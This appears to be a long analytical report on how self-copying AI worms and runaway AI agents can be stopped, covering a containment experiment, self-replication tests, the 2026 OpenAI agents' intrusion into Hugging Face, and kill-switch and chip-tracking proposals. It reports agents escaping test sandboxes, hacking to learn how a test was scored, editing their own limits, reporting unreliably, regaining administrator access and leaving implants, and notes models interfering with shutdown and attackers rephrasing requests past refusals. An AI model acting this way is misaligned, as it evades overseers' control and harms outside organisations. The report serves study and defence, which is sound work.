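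That claim is too strong for the copies on small machines. If defenders shut down every GPU machine these copies could reach, the copies would have no model to consult and could presumably do little until one became available. In the test network, defenders would have had to shut down up to five machines, plus any the worm was using outside the network. The traffic between the small machines and the GPU machines would also help defenders find them, much as the relay traffic helped the FBI map Snake.

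The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or three or four machines a day, because it consults the model hundreds of times for each target. A team that could clean and repair five machines a day would have gained on it, provided the team also fixed the weakness through which the worm had entered each one. Keeping up could be much harder in a large network with many GPUs, where more copies would be working at the same time. Faster models would also make the worm spread more quickly.

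The experimental worm could tell when another copy had already taken a machine, and skipped it. If defenders could imitate whatever sign it looked for, they might also be able to protect individual computers in advance, with something like the kill switches in Stuxnet and WannaCry. Guan and colleagues do not discuss this defense, and a worm that can revise its methods might learn to ignore a false sign.

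### Limits outside the program's reach

During the experiment, copies of the worm sometimes altered limits that the researchers had placed in its code, although the researchers had not asked it to improve itself. They had expected that a program with full control of a machine could not reliably enforce limits on itself, so they had put the barriers they relied on elsewhere.

Guan and colleagues ran every copy of the worm inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. A separate program called a hypervisor creates the virtual machines and controls their access to the outside. The worm could change anything inside its virtual machine but had no access to the hypervisor. The researchers' general rule was that containment must be enforced somewhere with privileges the contained program cannot obtain.

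The researchers used four barriers to contain the worm. A hypervisor-side filter blocked all outgoing traffic except what they had specifically allowed. A server supplied stored copies of software so that the worm seemed to have internet access, and further blocks closed the remaining routes out of the laboratory's own servers. The fourth barrier was a service that provided cryptographic proof that the worm was running inside the laboratory, to prevent anyone from accidentally starting it elsewhere. A separate program monitored the barriers and restored any that failed.

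The fourth barrier works somewhat like an implant that stops when it loses contact, because a copy that can't get the proof is not supposed to run. On its own, it would be weak against a program that can edit its own code, since the program might remove the check. Blocking the traffic from outside avoids this problem.

Because a copy of the worm could change its own code, the researchers did not trust its records of what it had done. They inspected each machine separately and counted a success only if the inspection agreed with the records. Anyone trying to stop such a worm would face the same problem, because a copy's report that it had shut down would not prove that it had.

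### Models that copy themselves

Guan and colleagues studied how far a worm could spread through a varied network. A month earlier, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a narrower test of whether a model could break into a machine and install a complete working model there. The researchers gave an agent a single instruction and one vulnerable server to attack. A run succeeded if the new copy of the model answered questions.

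| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The two Qwen models did better than commercial models from the year before, and the smaller one matched GPT-5.4. Each model had only a few dozen runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the improvement between generations of commercial models is too large to be chance.

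The commercial models could not copy themselves because their makers keep the parameters private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. An attacker could likewise use a strong commercial model to break in and leave an open-weight one behind. Anthropic or OpenAI could close the attacker's account after the first break-in, but that would not affect the model already running on the victim's machine.

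An open-weight model may refuse to carry out an attack, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 77 of 124 runs. However, an attacker who controls the machine can rephrase the request, work around the refusal in other ways or switch to another model, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, would not see this. Qwen3.6-27B refused much less often than Qwen3.5-122B and succeeded more often.

In a further test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and let it run unaided. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes to copy itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. They then ended the experiment, although the last copy was ready to continue. They conclude that such an agent can be contained only by disabling every copy.

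The targets in the four-country chain were even easier to break into than those in the Toronto experiment. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the next machine was always at the address the agent had been told to attack. The chain is good evidence that a copy can carry on the work, but little evidence of how quickly a copy would find suitable victims by itself.

Copying a model is also easy to notice. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B would be 54 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM. On many office networks, a transfer of that size would stand out if the receiving machine had never received one before. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the attacking machine. Hugging Face could in principle block those downloads, but not the direct copies.

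A much smaller model would be easier to hide and could run on an ordinary computer. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model with 8 billion parameters could make the decisions that an operator normally makes when controlling an implant. The researchers ran the model on a separate machine in an isolated laboratory, without building an implant, and had it attack a system designed for practising break-ins.

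The model could read the results of a scan, choose an action, look at what happened and try again. It sometimes gained full control of the target, but it completed only 10.9% of its tasks. It invented commands, misread results and repeated actions that had already failed. A controlling program ranked the target's services and blocked some unsuitable commands, so the model alone would probably have done worse. On the other hand, You and colleagues used an ordinary model without training it for the work, and counted a task as complete only if it led to control of the system.

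At that rate, an ordinary command channel would be far more useful to an operator. A small model is attractive because the implant could work without that channel. An operator could give it a broad goal, and it could choose each step itself on an isolated network, whereas Stuxnet followed rules its makers had written after months of study. For now, the model is much less likely than those rules to do what the operator wants.

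### Why a state might accept less control

A state that worries more about exposure than about mistakes might prefer an agent that runs on the victim's hardware and never contacts anyone. States have more reason than most criminals to fear that investigators will trace an attack to them, and a command channel gives investigators something to trace. The FBI followed Snake's traffic from one victim to the next for years. A commercial AI provider may have records of the account, the payments and every prompt the malware sent. But states also seem to have the most to lose from an agent they can't recall, since a mistake could damage an ally or start a larger conflict.

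This would push states away from the tools that are easiest to stop. It would also weaken the common reassurance that careful, well-funded attackers will keep their tools under control because they have the resources to do so. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could combine an agent like theirs with rules for selecting targets to gain lasting access to chosen systems on a large scale.

Giving up the command channel would hide a state's involvement less than the state might hope. NotPetya's copies ran without remote commands, and the White House still blamed the Russian military within eight months. Investigators also look at the code, the choice of victims and how the attackers first got in. An agent that writes its own attacks might leave less code to compare with a group's earlier work, but its targets would still give some evidence of who had sent it.

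The argument also applies better to sabotage than to spying, since spies still need a route out for the stolen documents, and investigators can follow it. But a saboteur would lose some predictability. Stuxnet's makers could test a fixed program before they released it, while an agent that devises its attacks as it goes may behave differently in the next network. A state could not be sure that the agent would follow the rules in its code about what to target.

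### From the laboratory to a company's network

These agents would probably do less well in a real network. Most machines in a well-run company have no obvious weakness, and companies often divide their networks so that a captured workstation cannot reach the servers. The experimental worm's repeated failures would have triggered alarms on many monitored systems. Guan and colleagues noted that defenders could look for regular callbacks and passwords reused across machines, but the researchers had not tried to hide these signs, whereas a criminal would.

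The wider research they cite is mixed. In a 2025 risk assessment by Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues, none of 17 models completed a full attack against up-to-date defences. But when Justin Lin and colleagues tested an agent called ARTEMIS on an organisation's live network, it outperformed nine of ten professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to look for ways into their systems. This test is better evidence about real networks than either self-copying experiment, although ARTEMIS used large commercial models and did not try to spread copies of itself.

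The need for GPUs may be harder to overcome. The experimental model needed a powerful GPU, which many offices don't have. A worm in such an office's network would have to send its prompts to a machine elsewhere on the internet, and defenders who found that connection could block it.

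## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: how long it took to notice and stop them

An AI company can shut down agents running on its own computers at any time, which nobody could do with a worm that carries its own model, like the one in the Toronto experiment. But in 2026, AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems, and the companies sometimes learned of it only days or months later.

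The best documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

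That explanation of their purpose comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of agents, but it does describe the damage they did. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the attackers were a small minority, and a random check of a few agents might well have missed them.

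METR's figure for the board is fairly solid. Its investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in their records for the agents that had written them. They concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although the records had gaps and contained a bit over 90% of it. The figure of 700 depends more on judgement. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to read about 1,300 records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

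### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but it thinks something outside the agents stopped them, because so many ended together and it had not seen them discussing a shared time limit. It did not examine the ends of the records to check.

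OpenAI's chronology lists no stop order between 7 July, when the company let its cyber tests resume, and 19 July. Someone may have ended those runs for a routine reason, but probably not because of the attack, since OpenAI dates its first evidence of a connection with Hugging Face to 20 July.

The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. It revoked the passwords and keys they had taken, and contacted the cloud company Modal to close off a customer's machine that the agents were using as a base. Hugging Face's later technical timeline puts the last action the company could recover at 14:14 UTC that day.

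METR quotes the reasoning of three agents that lost access. One thought the service was probably overloaded and planned to wait for it to recover. Another considered getting a new key. The third told the message board that its key no longer worked. The first agent, like older malware that loses contact with its server, could not tell a defender's action from an ordinary fault.

Hugging Face therefore ended the attack, but it could not stop the agents themselves, which ran on OpenAI's computers. For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion while OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not.

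### Nine days to connect the two ends

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agents used, but thought the attacker might have been misusing a commercial model or running an open-weight one.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It said this would usually take days.

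On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, but neither company had yet made the connection.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents from another test were running. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

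OpenAI announced the breach of Hugging Face's systems on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own notice (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first got confidential data out of a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

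| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First data taken to OpenAI's alert | 199 hours |
| Alert to the start of the stop | 5.6 hours |
| Total | 205 hours |

Noticing the intrusions took 97% of the total time. If OpenAI had halted every agent within a second of the alert, it would have saved less than six hours, and the attack on Hugging Face had already been over for six days by then. Stopping the agents faster would have helped almost nothing unless OpenAI had also found out sooner what they were doing.

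The 199-hour figure may make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the alert on 19 July was not about Hugging Face. If the later agents had not misbehaved, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out what had happened, or might have learned it from Hugging Face.

### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as describing warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

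| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No stop reported |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents had overloaded a shared software server, and staff found they had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found; tests resumed on 7 July |
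| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on internal systems | Began stopping the tests the same day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a test that OpenAI controlled. They could have stopped it but did not think they should. OpenAI does not explain why. A test in which agents attack software will look like an attack when it is working properly, and the responders may have thought this explained what they saw.

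OpenAI intervened on 5 July, and rebuilding the server also erased the agents' messages. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet realize that the agents had been cooperating. The company fixed a security hole and restarted the tests, and within two days the agents had a new message board.

These episodes complicate the lesson of the 199 hours, because an observation also has to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to act on it. In May and June, OpenAI had the observation, but it apparently didn't reach anyone with both.

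The account of who saw what in May and June, and why nobody stopped the tests, comes from OpenAI alone, and no outsider has checked it. OpenAI set the dates for METR's review and agreed the questions with METR, which says the company's own investigation and planned remedies were outside the review's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says that the formal period started on 26 June, but that nearly all its records date from 7 July or later.

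### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's three intrusions

Two other sets of incidents took longer to become known. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's developer learned of this in August, and the Australian government received a report in September. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, with the first break-in in April.

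The blank cells in the table mark dates that the developers' accounts leave open.

| Incident | Date of the act | Developer's discovery | Stop | Notice to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | From 19 July, after the attack had ended | 20 July; the victim had already found the intrusion |
| Medicare portal | June | August | | September |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | April for the earliest | | | |

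Because only the months of the events are known, the Medicare delays can only be given as wide ranges. The developer was unaware of the intrusion for one to three months. The government learned of it two to four months after it happened. Between a day and two months of that delay came after the developer knew, and better monitoring of the agents would not have shortened that part. Until somebody tells the owner of a system about an intrusion, the owner may have no reason to change passwords or check what the intruder saw.

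At least two months passed between Anthropic's earliest intrusion and the public disclosure. The company may have discovered the intrusion and told the victim much sooner.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents within nine days of its start, largely because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and published an account that OpenAI could compare with its own evidence. The attack also left many traces, and Hugging Face's timeline contains about 17,600 actions by the agents. An agent that enters one portal leaves far fewer. The developer in the Medicare case needed at least a month. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that quiet intrusions may go undiscovered for longer, even when the developer could stop the agent immediately.

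There have been other cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. It mainly wants to learn why the agents misbehave, but a log would also show how long each company took to notice, if it recorded the dates of both the act and its discovery.

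### What remained after the agents stopped

One of Anthropic's models published a software package that ran on 15 systems. If the company had ended the model's run a second after publication, the package would still have been available, and anyone who installed it would still have run it. Someone would have had to take the package down to prevent new installations, then find the owners of the machines that already had it and get them to remove it. That may be manageable with 15 systems, but it is much harder when thousands of programmers install a package automatically, as with Shai-Hulud, because the company that made the model has no special power over their machines.

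OpenAI's agents similarly left implants on some of Hugging Face's machines. Each was a script that used a public dataset as its command channel, checking it for new commands every five seconds and posting results there. After most of the agents stopped on 12 July, any script still running could have kept checking for commands, and the remaining agents could have supplied them. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its passwords and keys.

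On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a secret key and some code that earlier agents had stored on OpenAI's server. They used these to regain administrator control, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They then began rebuilding the whole group of machines.

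The work could also pass from one agent to another. METR describes an agent that was running short of its allowance and gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Shutting down the first agent after that would have made little difference to the project.

Something similar seems to have happened through training. Part of the main model's training took place while agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the habit of contacting other agents through improvised channels. When OpenAI erased the board on 6 July, the habit was already part of the model, so deleting the messages did not remove it.

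Copied data cannot be recalled either. One agent took a private archive, encrypted it and put it in a public Hugging Face repository. But the harm to customers was apparently limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed the content of only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests.

Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI. The two accidents are more alike than the means of stopping them. The Morris worm ran on other people's computers, where its author could not switch it off, whereas OpenAI could switch off its agents because they ran on its own machines. Doing so would not undo what the agents had already done.

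### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether on 20 July and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July the company stopped training or using the main model and all models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used version that the earlier search had missed.

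Stopping the last known copy took nine days, even though one company owned all the machines and wanted the models shut down. The operator of a worm has the same problem of stopping every copy, on a larger scale.

OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. It is extending automated monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

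Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop one. The new practice might have led to a different decision in June, unless the responders had considered "it is only one of our tests" a good enough reason to continue. OpenAI is therefore also listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised cooperation between agents, and defining who may order a pause and who may approve a restart.

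An hour would be a great improvement on nine days. The 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over about 108 hours, an average of roughly 160 an hour. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on one machine to administrator control across several groups of machines. Pausing them in the first hour would still have left Hugging Face with an intrusion to clean up, but probably a much smaller one.

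OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been discussing their plans on the board for days, often explicitly. But OpenAI made this estimate afterward, when it knew what to look for. The next group of agents may do something the monitors aren't set up to report.

After the attack, which took place over a weekend, Hugging Face similarly adjusted its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

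In August OpenAI was still building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by task or type of agent. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

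## Building a stop for AI agents

OpenAI's planned halting tool is for agents that run openly on the company's own computers, which makes the task easier than a malware operator's. Every message a covert attacker sends risks discovery, but a lawful operator doesn't need to hide its traffic, so its agents can stay in constant contact. If an agent requested permission once a second, and each request and reply together took a kilobyte, the traffic would total about 86 megabytes a day, roughly the size of a couple of minutes of high-definition video.

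Lawful operators have other advantages. They usually own or rent the machines their agents run on, so they can switch an agent off without sending it anything. They can also keep a list of every copy, rehearse a shutdown on the live system and ask a cloud company or the police for help.

People may depend on a lawful AI agent to book hospital appointments or watch a network for intruders, so a stop that goes off too easily, or that an outsider can trigger, is itself dangerous. Malware operators don't have this problem, because nobody suffers when a worm stops by mistake.

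### Where the old trade-off returns

Some agents will have to work without a constant connection. A ship's network may be offline for weeks, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a drone. Jamming will halt the drone's agent if the agent is designed to stop when it loses contact, and will prevent operators from recalling it if it is designed to keep running.

A state that uses agents in secret faces the covert attacker's problem again. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) expect AI to remove limits that come from human labour, such as the number of campaigns a team can run at once. They judge a strategic cyber weapon by speed, intensity and control, the three variables in Maschmeyer's trilemma. But they define control as the owner's ability to use the weapon repeatedly and influence an adversary with it. A weapon that nobody could call off might fully meet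 that definition, and a government that chose its weapons this way would have little reason to pay for a means of recall.

Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because some of the people who run their own copies won't want a stop at all.

### The West Point agenda

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider problem as a "control deficit", a growing gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and the means of using them responsibly. The researchers, from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, developed this account in weekly discussions over three months, using published research and advice from unnamed specialists. The paper is therefore expert opinion and reports no new tests.

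They describe four problems that make one another worse. Agents are unreliable and easy to manipulate, so the people who work with them don't trust them. Organisations therefore delay using them, and governments don't get the experience they need to write good rules. Without those rules, new abilities reach adversaries as easily as defenders. Adversaries then use agents, which pressures defenders to deploy their own before anyone has fixed the faults.

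Dotterrer and colleagues want to address both sides of this cycle at once. In offensive operations, people would direct the agents and compensate for their weaknesses, and the agents' independence would vary by phase. They acknowledge that the right amount of checking is an open question. If a person has to approve every action, the agent loses its speed, but if checks are too rare, errors build up unnoticed. They also call for agents that can explain their decisions and for tests that resemble real networks with active defenders. They suggest that AI companies could give approved military users models without the usual civilian restrictions.

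The authors judged that fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated opponents were not yet feasible, partly because GPT-5.2 Codex had failed completely in one test of multi-stage operations. OpenAI's agents have since kept up an attack on Hugging Face for days. This weakens that judgement and makes it more serious that the agenda's research priorities don't include a way to stop or recall an agent.

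Dotterrer and colleagues recommend that rules start from the EU's AI regulation and the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The EU regulation requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. But it exempts purely military systems and leaves engineers to decide what the button should be connected to.

### Cutting the agent off from outside

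An agent needs a computer to run on, a network to reach other systems, and credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) to get into them. Its operator can withdraw any of these without asking the agent to do anything. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

| What the operator withdraws | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
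| Computing power | The agent itself | Programs it started elsewhere, and other agents with the same task |
| Network access | Its contact with outside systems | Its work on the machine where it runs |
| Credentials | Its access to the services that accept them | The agent, using any credentials the operator doesn't know about |

An operator will often need to block the network, cancel the agent's credentials and stop the machine. An operator who wants to investigate afterwards would do best to block the network first, and to pause the machine without erasing its memory.

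Cancelling a credential doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services check with the issuer that a token is still valid each time someone presents it. Others check only its signature and expiry date, which is faster, but they accept a cancelled token until it expires. A token that lasts an hour can keep working for up to an hour after it is cancelled.

This kind of stop fails if the agent can reach the controls. An agent with administrator access, which OpenAI's agents gained, might restore its own permissions. The best answer is to follow the Toronto worm researchers' rule and enforce limits from a place the agent cannot reach. An operator can also send all of an agent's traffic through one gateway and close it in an emergency. If the agent has no other way out, this cuts it off without anyone having to find every credential first.

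An abrupt stop can also do damage. If an agent halts halfway through moving a database, the records may end up split between two systems. Engineers can reduce this risk by having agents work in small steps that a person can finish or reverse. They can also limit in advance how much there will be to clean up. Dotterrer and colleagues point to a rule in which Meta advises against giving one agent private data, untrusted material and the power to take consequential actions all at once.

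### A signed order to stop

An operator with agents on thousands of customers' computers might not control those machines or their networks, and may prefer to send one shutdown order to all the agents. A supervising program running alongside each agent would check the order's signature and, if it is valid, shut the agent down. Without that check, a stranger could halt the agents, as a researcher halted the WannaCry worm.

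With a signature comes Conficker's weakness, that nobody can give the order without the key. A thief who had the key could also shut down every agent at the worst possible moment. The operator can reduce both risks by dividing the authority. Suppose five people each hold a key, any two of them can sign a stop order, and each answers an emergency call nine times out of ten. The chance that at least two answer is

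1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.9995,

compared with 0.9 for a single keyholder. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting any one key, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.1%. Both results assume that the five succeed or fail independently. That is too generous if they all work in one building or keep their keys on the same kind of device.

The stop keys should also be different from the keys for sending new instructions. Someone who stole enough stop keys could then cause an outage but not take over the agents.

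Signing a stop order doesn't help if the order never reaches the agent. The agent may be offline, or whoever controls its network may block the message. A signed order is also useless to a victim who doesn't know whose agent it is. Hugging Face was in that position for about a week.

### Permission that runs out

A blocked stop order matters less if an agent needs regular permission to continue. The operator issues a signed pass valid for 15 minutes, and the agent must get a new one when it expires. To stop the agent, the operator withholds the next pass.

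Suppose an agent renews its 15-minute pass at 12:00 and the operator withdraws permission at 12:01. The agent can keep acting until 12:15. The delay can never exceed 15 minutes, and it averages 7.5 minutes if withdrawals come at random times. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together had about 160 recorded actions an hour. At that rate, they could have taken about 40 more in 15 minutes.

Suppose instead that the permission server breaks down at 12:01. Agents stop as their passes expire, and by 12:16 all of them have stopped, including those that were working properly. They stay stopped until the server recovers. A longer pass would let agents keep working through a longer outage, but it would also let an agent act for longer after its permission is withdrawn. A shorter pass has the opposite effects.

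| Length of pass | Longest action after withdrawal | Outage that stops every agent | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | Over 1 minute | Tests of an agent's hacking ability |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Over 15 minutes | Office work on a reliable network |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | Over 24 hours | A remote site with a poor connection |
| 60 days | 60 days | Over 60 days | A ship on a long voyage |

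The malware operator's dilemma recurs in the last row. A 60-day pass lets the ship's agent work through the whole voyage, but its owner may be unable to recall it during those 60 days.

Agents can avoid many short interruptions by renewing their passes early. If they renew a 15-minute pass only when it expires, a three-minute outage temporarily stops about a fifth of them. If they get a new 15-minute pass every five minutes, each has at least ten minutes left when an outage begins, so the same outage stops none. But an agent that loses permission can then keep acting for 12.5 minutes on average instead of 7.5.

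Backup servers help with longer outages, as long as they don't share a power supply or a software fault with the main one. The operator also has to defend all the servers against attack. Someone repeatedly tried to knock WannaCry's sinkhole offline, and an intruder might do the same to a permission server to stop the agents guarding a company's network.

When its pass expires, the agent should do something safe, such as finishing the current step and handing over to a person. It should not destroy files, as Shai-Hulud reportedly does when it loses contact. Something other than the agent should also check the expiry time, since the agent might set its clock back. A simple way to do this is to use the pass as the agent's credential, so that outside services refuse the pass once it has expired.

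None of this helps if the operator keeps renewing a pass when it should refuse. In the 199 hours before OpenAI's alert, an automatic system would have renewed a 15-minute pass nearly 800 times. It would be safer to make each renewal depend on a fresh check of what the agent has been doing.

### Stop features in AI chips

All these designs depend on an operator who wants to be able to stop the agent. A control in the chip could in principle also work against operators who don't, such as criminals running an open-weight model in a data centre. According to Reuters, Democratic congressman Bill Foster planned a bill in 2025 that would have required regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips after their sale and for preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up.

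Foster wanted to fight chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

Tracking a chip and disabling it require different features. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method of tracking. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For example, a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make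 it seem nearer. The server can estimate the chip's location this way but cannot switch the chip off.

Supporters' best argument for tracking is that it already works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible. The chips already report their temperature and power use, so a location check would be a small addition. The argument for a licence check is that a smuggled chip still works if it is only tracked, while one that could not start without a licence would be worth much less to a smuggler.

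Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its best argument is that a switch able to disable chips everywhere is a single point of failure. Anyone who gained control of it could turn off the Nvidia processors in hospital scanners and airport radar systems. Owners could not remove a flaw in the hardware. Nvidia compared the idea to the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

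The company also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers have good reason to avoid a chip that another government can switch off. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, and the company published its statement in Chinese as well as English.

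Nvidia's argument is strong against a secret switch that works on every chip, but much weaker against location checks, which disable nothing. A publicly known licence check would fall in between, because a stolen signing key or a broken licence server could still disable a great many machines. Lawmakers could limit the damage by applying the check only to the most advanced data-centre chips, which would probably spare most scanners and radar systems.

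In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, said the proposed tracking requirements were untested and might be unworkable. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They did not put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

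On 30 November, with its chief executive about to testify in Congress, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a customer has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts its coverage at more than 100,000 processors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's server collects read-only data and sends it to Nvidia. The tool tracks chips but has no kill switch, so it doesn't conflict with Nvidia's objection to kill switches. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not announced a penalty for customers who don't comply.

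### What Congress is close to passing

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, covers only the tracking half of his plan. Members of both chambers introduced it in May 2025. The White House supported the general idea that summer, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

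Support grew in November, during a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December. As of 4 December Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

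According to Eastland, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The authorities could find a diverted chip but not disable it. Stronger features could follow, since the Senate bill published by the US Congress in 2025 called for the department to assess further security mechanisms within a year. Infobae reports that Foster has said he will propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and each would have to verify its licence before connecting.

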